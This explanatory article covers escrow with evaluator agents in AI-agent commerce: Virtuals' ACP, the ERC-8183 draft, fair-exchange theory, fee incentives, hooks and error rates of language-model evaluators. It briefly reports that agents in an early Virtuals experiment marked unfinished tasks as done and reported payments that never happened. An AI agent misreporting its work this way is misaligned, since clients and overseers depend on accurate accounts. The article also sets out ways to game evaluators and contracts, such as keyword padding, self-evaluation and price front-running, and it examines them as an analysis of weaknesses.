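# Escrow and evaluator agents in commerce between AI agents

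## Why agents that hire agents need escrow and a judge

Escrow with an evaluator lets AI agents trade when neither side has reason to trust the other. An AI agent here is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks on its own and can spend money from a digital wallet. One agent, the client, orders work and puts up the money, and another, the provider, does the work. A third party or a program holds the money in escrow until a stated condition is met, in this case approval by an evaluator, which is often an AI agent too. If the evaluator approves the work, the provider gets the money, and if it refuses, the client gets the money back. The main systems of this kind are the Agent Commerce Protocol of Virtuals, a company whose platform hosts AI agents with blockchain wallets, and ERC-8183, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain that grew out of that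 protocol.

Suppose one agent orders a market research report from another for 100 USDC, a token pegged to the US dollar. The client wants twenty pages on electric bicycles in Portugal, covering how large the market is, who sells there and how fast it will grow. This is an ordinary job. Agents that use Virtuals Protocol's *acp-cli* tool hire each other through escrowed jobs in USDC, and RockawayX, an investment firm, mentions research among the work that agents on the Virtuals network pass to each other.

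### Who goes first

If the client pays first, the provider can keep the 100 USDC and send nothing, or send twenty pages of filler, and the client has no chargeback because the payment was a blockchain transfer. If the provider delivers first, the client can read the report and never pay, and the provider can't take the report back because the client can keep a copy. Jansen Teng, the head of Virtuals, described the same two risks in Cerebral Valley's *Virtuals is in pursuit of a true Agent-to-Agent Economy*, saying that a buyer that settles at the end of the month may choose not to pay, and a buyer that pays up front may not get the work.

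Transactions between agents can go wrong even when nobody acts in bad faith. In early 2025, Virtuals tried to get an "influencer" agent to buy pictures from an agent that generated memes. Teng says a single successful action took 20 to 30 tries. The agents would treat unfinished tasks as done, report payments that had never gone through, or deliver empty images.

Computer scientists call the underlying difficulty the fair exchange problem, and they have proved that two parties cannot solve it alone. In the version defined in *Fair Exchange* (Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, 2003), each party holds an electronic item and a description of the item it wants in return. A fair protocol must complete the swap if both parties follow the rules and both items match their descriptions. It must eventually end for any party that follows the rules. If a party cheats or an item does not match its description,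 no honest party may lose anything of value.

The proof, which they credit to a 1980 paper by Even and Yacobi, starts by assuming that such a protocol exists without a third party. The client and provider exchange messages in rounds. Since the protocol ends, there is some round *n* after which the client first has enough to count as having the report. The provider distrusts the client, so it will take part in round *n* only if it has already secured the payment in some earlier round *n′*. But between *n′* and *n*, the provider has the money and the client does not have the report. A dishonest provider can stop there, so the protocol is not fair. Splitting the exchange into smaller messages does not help as long as each item is worth something only when complete, because a single message must still complete it.

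In *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010), Garbinato and Rickebusch proved that fair exchange is impossible without an identified process that every party trusts beforehand, even in a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time.

These results only rule out a guarantee. Strangers often trade successfully without a referee, because the seller cares about its reputation or because the sums are small. Teng's remedy relies partly on small sums, attaching a small payment to each small piece of work so that neither side ever has much at stake. That suits a thousand calls to a price feed, but a market report is hard to divide. Most of its value is in the conclusions, and a client that buys the first two pages learns little about whether the other eighteen will be good.

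People who trade with each other usually rely on the law when a deal goes wrong. Pagnia and colleagues already doubted that it helps much online, because a lawsuit is expensive, its outcome is uncertain, and in most countries it was unclear what sort of proof from an electronic exchange a court would accept. Agents make legal action harder still. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that an agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or compel it to testify, and that neither shame nor a fine affects it. A court could still in principle hold responsible the person or company behind most agents, and Xu also describes present-day agents as depending on a human who holds the bank account or the keys. But that human can be hard to find, because anyone can generate a pair of cryptographic keys and trade under them anonymously. A client that has lost 100 USDC to such an address would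 probably spend more than that on learning who owns it.

### What a contract can hold, and what it can check

So there has to be a third party. A smart contract can take over part of that role. It is a program that holds and moves money by fixed rules, and it runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and none can rewrite alone. The client sends its 100 USDC to the contract, and after that neither side can move the money except as the code allows. Either agent can look up the balance, so the provider can confirm that the money is there before it starts work. This alone would have prevented the imaginary payments in Virtuals' experiment.

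The report itself stays outside the contract. The ledger usually holds a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even a comma in the file. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) has the provider record its deliverable (the work it hands in) as a 32-byte reference, for example the hash of a file that it keeps elsewhere. The hash identifies which file the provider submitted. If the provider later claims to have submitted a better version, that version's hash will not match. But nobody can tell from the hash alone whether the file is a careful market report or an empty page.

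In the textbook solution to fair exchange, both parties hand their items to a trustee, who checks both and then passes them on. The ERC-8183 contract holds only the money. The report is sent separately, so a client that reads it before the refusal ends up with both the report and the refund.

The contract can release payment on its own for objective tasks, whose results a program can check against a fixed rule. Xu gives the example of a computing job in which the client deposits the payment, the provider submits a cryptographic proof that it completed the computation, and the contract verifies the proof and releases the money. Pagnia and colleagues point out that a program can also check a delivered copy of a widely used software package by comparing its hash with a published reference value. This check only works if the correct file already exists, so it can't be used for a report that has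 yet to be written.

The report is mostly a subjective task, meaning that its result takes judgement to assess. Someone has to decide whether the sources are good, whether the growth estimate is sensible, and whether the provider covered the competitors that matter. Pagnia and colleagues found the same problem with software advertised as "high performance", a promise too vague for any formal check. A program can check goods accurately only against a complete formal description, which they thought was impossible to write in many cases and very costly in most others.

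If a program checks the work against a list of requirements instead of judging its quality, a provider can pass with a worthless report. The client might demand a PDF of at least twenty pages that names five competitors and contains the words "market share" and "forecast". Pagnia and colleagues describe nearly the same case. A buyer wants a text on certain subjects and writes a routine that scans for keywords. The seller, who is allowed to inspect the routine beforehand to make sure it does nothing harmful, pieces together an arbitrary text that contains the keywords and passes the check. Formally, nobody has acted unfairly, but the buyer has paid for a useless text. On a public blockchain anyone can read the rule, so a provider can do this without the client's cooperation.

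Real jobs mix the two kinds. A program can check the report's file format, length and delivery date, so there is no reason to pay a judge for that. But somebody has to read the report to judge the part the client actually wanted. That reader need not hold the money, since Pagnia and colleagues observed that one trusted party can carry out the exchange while another validates the goods. Escrow with an evaluator separates the roles in this way. The evaluator compares the report with the acceptance criteria, which the parties agreed on beforehand, and the contract acts on the evaluator's verdict.

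### What payment protocols establish

The payment protocols that agents use for smaller purchases leave this part out. One of them, x402, started by Coinbase, builds payment into ordinary web requests. As Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, an agent asks a server for something, the server responds with the status code 402 ("Payment Required") and machine-readable instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The buyer therefore pays first. This hardly matters for a database lookup at a tenth of a cent, but for the report it puts the whole risk back on the client. A completed x402 payment is good evidence that the client's wallet authorised a transfer and that the money moved, but it provides no evidence about the report.

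Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with authority. Its overview raises the questions of how to validate that an agent may act for its user, and whether the user, developer, merchant or payment network is accountable when an agent misreads a request or invents product details and buys the wrong thing. IETF's *VCAP* (2026), a draft protocol that ties payment to evidence of delivery, accordingly treats AP2 as a layer for authorisation and mandates, and does not assume that it defines escrow, refunds or settlement. It classifies x402 as a payment rail. With a flawless AP2 mandate, the client's owner can show that the agent had permission to spend 100 USDC on a report about Portuguese electric bicycles, but the report may still be worthless.

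### How Virtuals introduced the evaluator

Teng makes the same distinction between payment and what he calls commerce settlement, which includes what happens when a buyer is unhappy with the product. Virtuals designed its Agent Commerce Protocol (Virtuals ACP) to cover both. It is unrelated to the OpenAI and Stripe checkout protocol with the same initials. Virtuals published a paper on the idea in February 2025, opened the network to early adopters in June, and launched the public beta on 3 July. RockawayX gives that date, and David C (2025), in *Virtual's ACP Grows DeFAI*, a newsletter of 4 July, says the launch happened "yesterday". The research firm Four Pillars dates the launch to February, when the paper was published.

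A job under the protocol has four phases, which Forkast lists as request, negotiation, transaction and evaluation. In the request phase, the client approaches a provider about the report. The two then negotiate scope and price and sign the result. In the transaction phase, the 100 USDC goes into escrow and the provider does the work. In the evaluation phase, an evaluator agent compares the report with what the parties signed, and the money goes to the provider or back to the client. Other accounts divide the same sequence differently. Mao and colleagues begin with negotiation and count settlement as a separate phase, while Four Pillars places evaluation before a last phase in which the payment goes through. A later variant, Virtuals Protocol's *ACP Fund Transfer v2*, adds a delivery phase and marks evaluation as optional, so a job on the network may go unevaluated. Its worked example is a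 deposit into a yield-earning position, and much of the result of such a job is visible on the ledger anyway.

For work like the report, the evaluation phase matters most. Google Cloud, which supplies one of the models that do the evaluating, calls this phase the "final trust checkpoint" in its customer story *Virtuals Protocol*. It acknowledges that evaluation is non-trivial when both the request and the output are in natural language.

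ERC-8183, a proposed convention for applications on Ethereum, dates from 25 February 2026. Forkast reports that Virtuals developed it with the Ethereum Foundation's dAI team. Its main change is to separate the judge from the platform. A commenter in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, who runs a service that scores agents on the Virtuals marketplace, wrote that Virtuals had bundled evaluation into the platform, with one entity handling job acceptance, validation and the release of payment. The commenter sells a service that fits the new role, but the draft does give the evaluator its own address. The client names that address when it creates the job, and once the provider has submitted its work, only that address can mark the job as completed.

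The evaluator's address may belong to an AI agent, to the client itself, or to another smart contract that verifies a proof, which works for objective tasks. If the client is the evaluator, the provider still has its original problem, because the client decides whether to pay after the work has been delivered.

The draft's code fixes who gives the verdict and what happens to the money afterwards, but it doesn't specify how the evaluator reaches the verdict. CryptoSlate was therefore generous in describing the draft as crypto's attempt to make judgement "programmable".

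### Where the trust goes

Mao and colleagues call the evaluator agent a "trust primitive". In computing, a primitive is a basic component used to build larger things, and the idea is that agents can build a trade in subjective work on top of evaluators. This trade still requires trust, but instead of the client having to trust the provider or the provider having to trust the client, both have to trust the evaluator. If it approves a worthless report (a false approval), the client loses 100 USDC, and if it rejects a sound one (a false rejection), the provider has worked for nothing.

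Moving trust from the providers to an evaluator can still help a lot. A client that hires fifty providers a week cannot vet them all, but it may be able to vet one evaluator and use it for all fifty jobs. An outside evaluator also has no stake in the 100 USDC, unless someone offers it a share. But relying on one evaluator concentrates the risk. Mao and colleagues note that the evaluator is a new attack surface. If it has a weakness, all fifty jobs are exposed.

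Pagnia and colleagues named two properties that a third party needs to be useful in an exchange. The parties must know what procedure it follows, and it must eventually respond. A smart contract does well on both counts because its code is public and the blockchain keeps running. An AI evaluator does worse because, even if the parties can read its instructions, nobody can reliably predict from them what a language model will decide about a particular report on electric bicycles, and nothing in the contract can force it to answer. ERC-8183 handles an evaluator's failure to respond by giving each job an expiry time, after which the client can reclaim its money whether or not the report was good. The core protocol has no remedy for a bad verdict. The draft recommends that implementers connect it to ERC-8004, a separate standard for registries of agents' identity and reputation.

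## How an escrowed job runs from funding to payout

Under ERC-8183, every job is an entry in a smart contract. The entry records the client, the provider, the evaluator, a description of the work, the price, the deadline and the job's current state. A job starts as Open, becomes Funded when the client's money arrives and Submitted when the provider hands in its work, and ends as Completed, Rejected or Expired. Only certain addresses can move a job to its next state, and jobs never move backwards.

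### From creation to submission

In the example of the market report for 100 USDC, the client opens the job by calling `createJob`, which sets the evaluator, the deadline and the description. The client cannot change these later, because the draft has no function for doing so. Crapis and colleagues suggest using the description for the job brief or a reference to it. The client can name the provider immediately or leave that field blank and fill it in once, for instance after collecting bids. No money has moved yet, and the client can still cancel the job.

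Under the specification, either the client or the provider then sets the price by calling `setBudget`, and either can change it while the job is open. The provider never has to formally accept the job, so a client could name a provider, set a price and fund the job without the provider knowing.

To fund the job, the client authorises the contract to take USDC from its wallet, then calls `fund`, which moves the 100 USDC into escrow. The price is now fixed, and the client can no longer cancel, even if the provider is slow or the client has found the same figures elsewhere. Crapis and colleagues designed it this way to protect a provider that has started work. However, the evaluator can still reject a funded job before the provider has submitted anything, in which case the client gets its 100 USDC back and a provider halfway through the report gets nothing.

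When the report is ready, the provider calls `submit` with the 32-byte reference to its file. The provider can submit only once, so it cannot replace the reference if it later finds an error in a table.

### Approval, rejection and expiry

Now only the evaluator can decide the outcome. If it calls `complete`, the contract pays the provider in the same transaction, and if it calls `reject`, the contract returns the money to the client. The evaluator can attach a reason to either verdict, usually the hash of a longer explanation.

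A client that likes the report cannot release the payment itself unless it is also the evaluator. A commenter in the discussion thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft asked why clients can't release payment, since this would be faster and more private when nobody disagrees, and was told about this exception.

Once the deadline has passed, anyone can call `claimRefund` on a job that is still funded or submitted. The money can only go to the client, so a stranger can safely make the call if the client's own agent is offline. Because a submitted job can be refunded before it is evaluated, the deadline has to leave enough time for the evaluator as well as the provider. In one test described in the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft, two jobs had a two-hour deadline left over from an automated script, and both expired before the evaluators got to them. The operator gave the next jobs seven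 days. Another implementer proposed that wallets refuse to fund a job with less than a day left before its deadline.

All of these endings are final. Crapis and colleagues write in their security warnings: "No dispute resolution or arbitration; reject/expire is final." They also warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject as it pleases, and recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs. A commenter compared the draft with Alkahest, an existing escrow system in which the money stays in escrow after a refusal and the provider can try again until the deadline. Under ERC-8183, one wrong table in an otherwise good report can end the job, and the client has to create and fund a new job to get the table fixed.

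Jobs on Virtuals' own network pay out in much the same way. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced Virtuals ACP jobs on the Base blockchain that clients fund through x402. All Virtuals ACP jobs on Base share a single escrow contract, which pays the provider the budget minus platform and evaluator fees if the job succeeds and refunds the client if it fails or expires.

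### How the contract divides the money

Suppose the platform takes 1% and the evaluator 5%. If the evaluator approves the report, the contract pays 94 USDC to the provider, 1 to the platform and 5 to the evaluator. If the evaluator rejects it, or the job expires, the contract refunds the full 100 to the client.

The specification provides only for the platform's fee. The evaluator's fee appears in the reference code, the sample contract printed in the draft, which pays it only when `complete` is called. So an evaluator that reads all twenty pages and finds them worthless earns nothing.

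This rewards approval even without a bribe. Suppose checking a report costs the evaluator 0.50 USDC and seven in ten reports meet the criteria. An evaluator that checks ten reports and judges them all correctly collects 35 USDC in fees and spends 5 on checking, for a profit of 30. An evaluator that approves all ten without reading them makes 50. The careful evaluator may still earn more in the long run if clients notice the difference and switch evaluators, but the contract does nothing to encourage this.

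Some implementers have changed the rule. The operators of the test deployment with the two-hour deadlines gave 80% of the evaluation fee to the evaluator and 20% to a treasury, whichever verdict the evaluator reached. They later replaced the percentage with a fixed fee per evaluation, according to a post on Crapis and colleagues' draft. The operator of one evaluator had complained in the thread on that draft that a percentage does not reflect the cost of the work, because scoring a single wallet takes more than thirty queries to blockchain servers as well as data from an outside supplier. Evaluators that could not cover their costs would refuse small jobs.

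Paying an evaluator the same fee whether it approves or rejects the work removes the reward for approving, but the evaluator still earns as much without reading the report as it does by reading it. The specification returns the whole escrow to the client when a job fails, so the fee for a rejection would have to come from outside the escrow.

### When the client or a contract is the evaluator

A client that names itself as the evaluator can also cancel at any time after funding, even before the provider has submitted anything. The reference code pays the evaluator's fee to whoever holds that role, so if this client approves the report, it gets 5 USDC back and its net cost is 95 USDC. The provider still receives 94 USDC.

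The evaluator's address can also belong to another smart contract. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, using an unmodified ERC-8183 escrow on a local test blockchain. Providers computed the hashes of four documents, and an evaluator contract received each document and recomputed its hash before deciding. An ordinary approval took 81,523 gas, the unit in which Ethereum prices computation. The evaluator contract used 247,870 to 1,702,640 gas, roughly three to twenty-one times as much, to check files of 6 to 42 kilobytes. Hashing is among the simplest checks, so more demanding ones have to run off the blockchain, with the contract examining only a short proof or a signed result.

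For subjective work, an evaluator contract can collect decisions that people or agents make elsewhere. BNB Chain's *APEX v1 · Design* (2026) describes one that approves the work unless the client objects within a set time and enough voters back the objection. In its example, a 100 USDC job with a 5% platform fee and a three-day objection window pays the provider 95 USDC and the platform 5. This version has no evaluator fee. Anyone can trigger the payment once the window has closed, so the provider doesn't have to wait for a particular agent to do it.

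### Hooks

A client can attach another contract, called a hook, to a job. The escrow contract calls the hook before and after each of the main steps, from choosing the provider to giving the verdict. The call before a step can block it. For example, a hook might block funding unless the provider is on an approved list. The call after a step can perform further actions, such as adding the outcome to a reputation registry. If this call fails, the whole step is undone, including any payment.

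This also gives a dishonest client a way to avoid paying. If its hook blocks every call to `complete`, the evaluator can't release the payment by approving the report, and the client takes a refund at the deadline. Crapis and colleagues advise clients to use hooks that are well known or that they have audited, but a provider has at least as much reason to read the hook before starting work. The reference code reduces the danger somewhat by accepting only hooks that the contract's administrator has approved.

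Crapis and colleagues deliberately kept hooks out of `claimRefund`. If a hook could block refunds too, a faulty or malicious one could lock the 100 USDC in the contract forever. As it is, the most a hook can do to the escrowed money is delay its return until the deadline. The provider has no similar way to bypass a hook. Because a hook isn't notified when a job ends in a refund, BNB Chain had to add a separate function to update its records.

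Hooks can also handle money outside the escrow, which the refund rule does not protect. In one of the draft's examples, a client hires an agent to exchange USDC for DAI, another dollar token. The client puts the agent's fee into escrow, and the hook sends the USDC to be exchanged to the provider as soon as the client funds the job. The provider must deposit the DAI with the hook before it can submit, and the buyer receives the DAI on approval. If the evaluator rejects the job, the hook returns the DAI to the provider, and the client's refund covers only the fee. Nothing in the example returns the original USDC. A client that handed over 1,000 USDC and set a fee of 10 would recover only the 10, whether the evaluator rejected the job or the provider took the 1,000 and never submitted anything.

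### Where the code and the specification differ

In late November 2026, the draft's reference code still differed from the draft's specification. BNB Chain's version follows the specification more closely on several of those differences and adds some limits of its own.

| | Specification | Reference code | BNB Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the price | Client or provider | Provider only | Client or provider |
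| Client confirms the price when funding | Required | Missing | Required |
| Jobs with a price of zero | Cannot be funded | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Submission after the deadline | No bar | No bar | Barred |
| Evaluator's fee | Not mentioned | On approval only | None |
| Highest total fee | No limit stated | 100% | 10% |
| Hook | Optional | Optional, from an approved list | Required |
| Limit on the gas a hook can use | Recommended | None | 1,000,000 |

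The missing price confirmation can cost the client money. Under the specification, the client includes the price it expects to pay in its call to `fund`, and the contract rejects the call if the price has changed. The reference code has no such check. A provider could quote 100 USDC, wait until the client sends its funding transaction, and raise the price to 150 in a transaction that the blockchain processes first. The contract would then take 150. This works only if the client has authorised the contract to withdraw at least that much, which it may have done to avoid authorising each job separately. The client cannot cancel after funding, so it would depend on the evaluator or the deadline to get its money back.

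The mismatch also breaks software. qntx's *erc8183*, a library for applications that use the standard, follows the specification and sends the expected price with its `fund` call. Ethereum contracts recognise a function by its name and the types of its inputs, so the reference code would not recognise this call. One of the implementers in the discussion thread had the same sort of error with the deadline, and its transactions failed until it corrected the format. The draft's example of a hook for bidding doesn't fit the reference code either. In the example, the client sets a maximum price before choosing a provider, but the code lets only the provider set one. The hook also has to check the winning bid when the client names the provider, and the code doesn't call the hook at that step.

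Two other weaknesses are in the specification as well as the code. The first is that the evaluator can still approve a job after the deadline, when a refund also becomes possible. If the report is still waiting for a verdict at that point, the evaluator can send an approval while someone else sends a refund request, and the contract carries out whichever arrives first. Sun and colleagues tested twelve cases of late approval in the unchanged escrow. The provider could collect in eight of them, and the refund came first in the other four. A client that has already read the report has a strong incentive to request a refund as soon as the deadline passes.

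A separate repository that accompanies Crapis and colleagues' draft, and is also labelled a reference implementation, gives the evaluator more time in this race. Once a provider has submitted work, nobody can force a refund until an hour after the deadline. The code printed in the draft has no such grace period, so a provider needs to know which version it is dealing with.

The other weakness is that one address can be both provider and evaluator, because `createJob` checks only that the evaluator field is not empty. A provider that is also the evaluator could submit the hash of a blank page, approve it, and collect 99 of the 100 USDC, with the other 1 going to the platform. A contract could easily compare the two addresses, which would catch a client that carelessly entered the same one twice but not a provider that runs the evaluator under a second address.

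### What the administrator can change

In the reference code, an administrator, initially whoever deploys the contract, can change both fees at any time, up to a combined 100%. Changes affect jobs already under way because the contract looks up the fees when it pays out, not when the client funds the job. A provider that agreed to a job expecting 94 USDC could receive nothing if the platform's share had risen to 95% by the time the work was approved. Refunds carry no fee, so the client would lose nothing if the job failed.

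The administrator can also replace the contract's code while the contract keeps its address and its money. The new code could, for example, send every client's escrow to the administrator. BNB Chain caps the platform fee at 10%, but the cap is part of the code, so an owner that can upgrade the contract can remove it. In the separate repository, the administrator can also pause jobs and, during the pause, use an emergency function to withdraw funds.

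Implementers have discussed ways to limit this. CardZero, a wallet service for agents that has run its own version of the standard on Base since April 2026, acknowledged in the discussion thread that a single key controlled its upgrades. It planned to require two of three keys and a 48-hour wait before any change. Another operator uses contracts that nobody can upgrade and delays changes to their settings by two days.

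A second key makes theft or a mistake less likely. The delay mostly helps clients that have not yet deposited money, because they can see the change coming and stay away. The client in a funded job cannot withdraw, and a provider that has submitted its report must rely on the evaluator to decide before the new rules take effect.

### How the evaluator gets to see the report

The evaluator cannot reconstruct the report from its hash, so the provider has to make the file available elsewhere. The draft does not define how. Typically the evaluator runs a program that watches the ledger for submissions, fetches the file, computes its hash and compares it with the recorded one. CardZero's program looks for new work every two minutes. For some jobs it downloads the deliverable from an address the provider supplies and checks it against a format the client has specified. For others it contacts the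 provider's web service and checks the response. There is also a manual option in which a person decides.

An evaluator can reject sound work because it cannot retrieve it. In the test deployment mentioned earlier, an evaluator rejected a job worth 5 test USDC because it could not retrieve the content behind the hash. The participants ran the job again with a proper way of delivering the file, and the evaluator approved it. If they had been strangers, the provider might have lost its fee. The provider has to keep the report online until the verdict, and it would be wise to keep evidence that it did.

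Comparing hashes works only if the provider has recorded a hash of the file. Sun and colleagues point out that the draft accepts any 32-byte reference, whether or not it is derived from the file's content. A provider that recorded an order number, for example, could show the evaluator a good report and send the client a different one, and the ledger would not reveal the switch.

The reference code publishes the reference in the blockchain's event log, which programs outside the blockchain can read but smart contracts cannot. An evaluator that is itself a smart contract therefore has to receive the reference from a hook or from whoever calls it. BNB Chain's version also stores the reference in the job entry, where other contracts can look it up.

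The provider's delivery method determines who else can read the report before payment. If the provider puts an unencrypted file at a public web address or on IPFS, a file-sharing network that locates files by their hashes, the client can read it, and so can any competitor that finds the address. BNB Chain's procedure relies on the client inspecting the work during the three days before payment to decide whether to object.

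The provider could instead send the report only to the evaluator. A client that gets a refund would then not also get the report, but the evaluator would hold a confidential document that it could leak or sell. The contract would also pay the provider after approval even if the client never received the report. To prevent this, the evaluator could forward the report when it approves the job, much as the trustee does in the textbook solution to fair exchange. The draft has no step for this, so the parties would have to arrange it themselves.

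## How an evaluator agent judges subjective work

Once the evaluator has the report, it has to decide whether these twenty pages on electric bicycles deserve 100 USDC.

### From report to verdict

An evaluator agent is usually a short program built around a language model. The program gives the model the client's request, the agreed terms and the report, together with instructions for judging and a fixed format for the answer. The model returns a score, often with an explanation. The program compares the score with a threshold and calls `complete` or `reject`.

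On the Virtuals network, Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, serves as "one of the generalist evaluation agents". According to Google Cloud, it compares the meaning of the request, the negotiated terms and the output, looks for omissions and "scope drift", and produces a structured result that determines whether the job is marked completed or rejected. In the market report, a missing growth forecast would be an omission, and eight pages on Spain would be scope drift. Google Cloud gives neither the threshold nor an error rate. It says Virtuals picked the model for its stable service, support for many languages, few refused queries and price. Those reasons concern Butler, the assistant through which people use the network, so they are little evidence of how well Gemini judges a market report.

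Sun and colleagues wrote a rubric for an experiment that covers relevance, correctness, completeness and how well an answer meets the user's requirements. The model gives each answer a whole-number score from zero (fails to address the request) to four (fully satisfies it), and three or more counts as approval. Under such a rule, the provider earns the same 94 USDC for a report that scores three as for one that scores four. It earns nothing for a report that scores two, even if the client could use half of it, because ERC-8183 has no partial payment.

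The reasons represented by the optional hash can be brief. In one test job from the discussion thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft, an agent rated a new crypto wallet 58 out of 100, and the evaluator approved the rating. The hashed reason was that 58 was a fair starting score for a wallet with no transactions.

Another participant in the same thread proposed a standard record listing the type of assessor, the verdict and a confidence level such as 0.87. The evaluator would store this record elsewhere and put its identifier in the reason field. The draft prescribes no format, so, as a commenter in the thread pointed out, nobody can compare the records of two evaluators that assess the same type of job.

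An evaluator's detailed reasons can still mislead. Virtuals uses evaluator agents to screen new agents before they "graduate", its term for passing review. Quicknode's *joey evaluator*, a registry listing, describes one that charges 0.01 per job and returns a pass or fail, a score and its full reasoning, but leaves the final decision to Virtuals' staff. In printmoneylab's *ACP Agent — Episode 5* (2026), a developer recounts putting a price-checking agent through a similar evaluator four times. The agent failed each time for a different reason: empty deliverables, a wrong setting, a lost connection, and a job that never appeared in its logs. A Virtuals employee then tested the agent by hand and found in 11 minutes that its code had never called the function that submits a deliverable. The first rejection, for empty deliverables, was therefore apparently right, but the three unrelated rejections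 that followed had convinced the developer that the evaluator was broken.

### Making vague terms checkable

If the job description asks for "a thorough report on the Portuguese electric bicycle market", two careful evaluators could reach opposite verdicts. The client can narrow the room for disagreement by listing what the report must do:

- give unit sales for the last full year and name the source
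- name at least five sellers and estimate each one's market share
- forecast sales for the next three years and state the assumptions
- explain how purchase subsidies affect demand

A program can count the sellers, and a model can check whether the report states its assumptions. The evaluator must still judge whether those assumptions are reasonable, but that is a much narrower question than whether the report is thorough.

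*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) used checklists like this for 413 business tasks that experts wrote from cases they had worked on. Each checklist has five to ten requirements, and graders mark each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. A response passes if it fulfils at least 60% of the checklist, with partials counting half, and averages at least three out of five on a general rubric. A report with four hits, two partials and two misses would score 62.5% and pass the checklist part.

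Explicit criteria seem to help both people and models grade subjective work. In *SoK: Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* (2026), legal experts' agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when they judged answers point by point. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, the correlation between a model's grades and expert grades was 0.204 without a structured rubric and 0.627 with one. Some of that gain may come from a weak baseline, because someone without financial expertise wrote the no-rubric prompt, which asked for quality scores.

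Gaps in the criteria can be hard to notice when models judge the work. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. They agreed well where the rules prescribed how to grade. Where the rules didn't specify how to grade the quality of the reasoning, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and the models overwhelmingly followed the majority's reading. Almost any AI evaluator could therefore reject work from a provider that read vague terms in the less common way, and the evaluators' agreement would make the terms look clearer than they were.

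### Proof that the work took place

Some systems try to replace the evaluator's judgement with proof. *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes an escrow that pays only after a "Proof of Task Execution". For the market report, the proof could include cryptographic evidence, produced with a tool called TLSNotary, that the provider had downloaded sales figures from a statistics office's web server. A signed token could hold hashes of the provider's inputs and outputs. Trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement about the program running inside it, could show that the provider used the software it promised.

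Such a proof would expose a provider that cites sources it never opened, which an evaluator reading only the finished report could easily miss. But the proof would be just as valid if the provider downloaded the right figures, ran the right software and still produced an absurd forecast.

TessPay requires more evidence as the price rises. Payments under $10 need only a light receipt, those from $10 to $1,000 need a TLSNotary proof, and larger ones need several notaries or an attestation from trusted hardware. A $5,000 report would come with better evidence of how the provider made it, but that would not make its conclusions sounder. Goenka and colleagues acknowledge that strictly binary proofs might miss subtle deviations and partial failures. They plan to add models that assess whether the output matches what the client wanted, which would bring back the judgement that the proofs were meant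 to replace.

Under the IETF's VCAP draft, by B. Stone of SwarmSync.AI, a verifier can open a web page, extract part of it and search for an expected phrase, or confirm that the page has changed. It can also send the work to a language model or a human reviewer, and the draft suggests human reviewers for subjective quality and complex deliverables. In every case, the verifier returns a pass or fail, a hash of the evidence, a log of its steps and a signature. The signature shows which verifier gave the verdict and that nobody has altered it since, but not how carefully the verifier reviewed the work.

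The draft also lets the provider specify in its delivery message what the verifier should check. The provider can name the phrase to search for, and can ask to skip automated verification and attest to its own work. A marketplace that accepted such requests would be paying based on the provider's own claims, even if the cryptography were sound.

Sun and colleagues argue that a proof of execution shows that work meets the terms only if the statement it proves contains the acceptance condition. For a sorting job, the condition is that the output has the same items as the input, in the right order, but nobody can write such a condition for whether a growth forecast is sensible.

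### How often evaluators get it wrong

An evaluator's false approval rate is the share of inadequate work that it approves, and its false rejection rate is the share of adequate work that it refuses. Sun and colleagues estimated both rates using answers that people had already rated. They drew 120 requests, each with one answer, from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of chatbot replies, taking 24 answers at each human helpfulness score from zero to four. They counted the 48 answers that scored three or four as adequate and the other 72 as inadequate. Fourteen models, eight running locally and six hosted by outside services, scored the answers without seeing the human ratings.

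The two errors trade off in the results for four models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The numbers in the first three names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

| Evaluator | Approved, of 72 answers below the human reference | Withheld approval, of 48 answers at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 (79%) | 4 (8%) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 (39%) | 17 (35%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 (26%) | 19 (40%) |
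| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 (22%) | 25 (52%) |

The smallest model approved nearly everything. The larger ones approved less of the bad work, but also less of the good work. Qwen3.6 Plus, which differs from the others in generation and settings as well as size, was stricter than the 9B model but no more accurate overall. The 9B model reached the right outcome for 82 of the 120 answers. Rejecting every answer unread would have given the right outcome for 72.

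Some models did not always give a usable verdict. At first, Sun and colleagues accepted only a whole number in a fixed format, and 825 of the 960 responses from the local models complied. GLM-5.3, a hosted model, gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers. In 38 of those cases, it used up its limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning and answering combined.

A more lenient program, which also accepted a single clear score with other text around it, recovered scores from 65 of the local responses, all from one small model, Ministral 3 3B. Those scores were high enough to approve 48 answers, 27 of which were below the human reference.

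To see where the money would go, Sun and colleagues fed the recorded judgements into an ERC-8183 escrow. They settled all 120 answers under each of the 14 evaluators and each of two rules that combine evaluators' votes, first with the strict program and then with the lenient one, for a total of 3,840 settlements.

| | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the provider | 952 | 1,019 |
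| Refunds after a rejection | 736 | 760 |
| Refunds at expiry, for lack of a usable verdict | 232 | 141 |

The escrow carried out every decision it received. The models' responses were identical in both columns, so the 67 extra payments came entirely from the program that read those responses. Of the 67, 40 went to answers below the human reference. A provider could lose its fee because its evaluator wrote "Score: 3, a solid report" instead of just "3".

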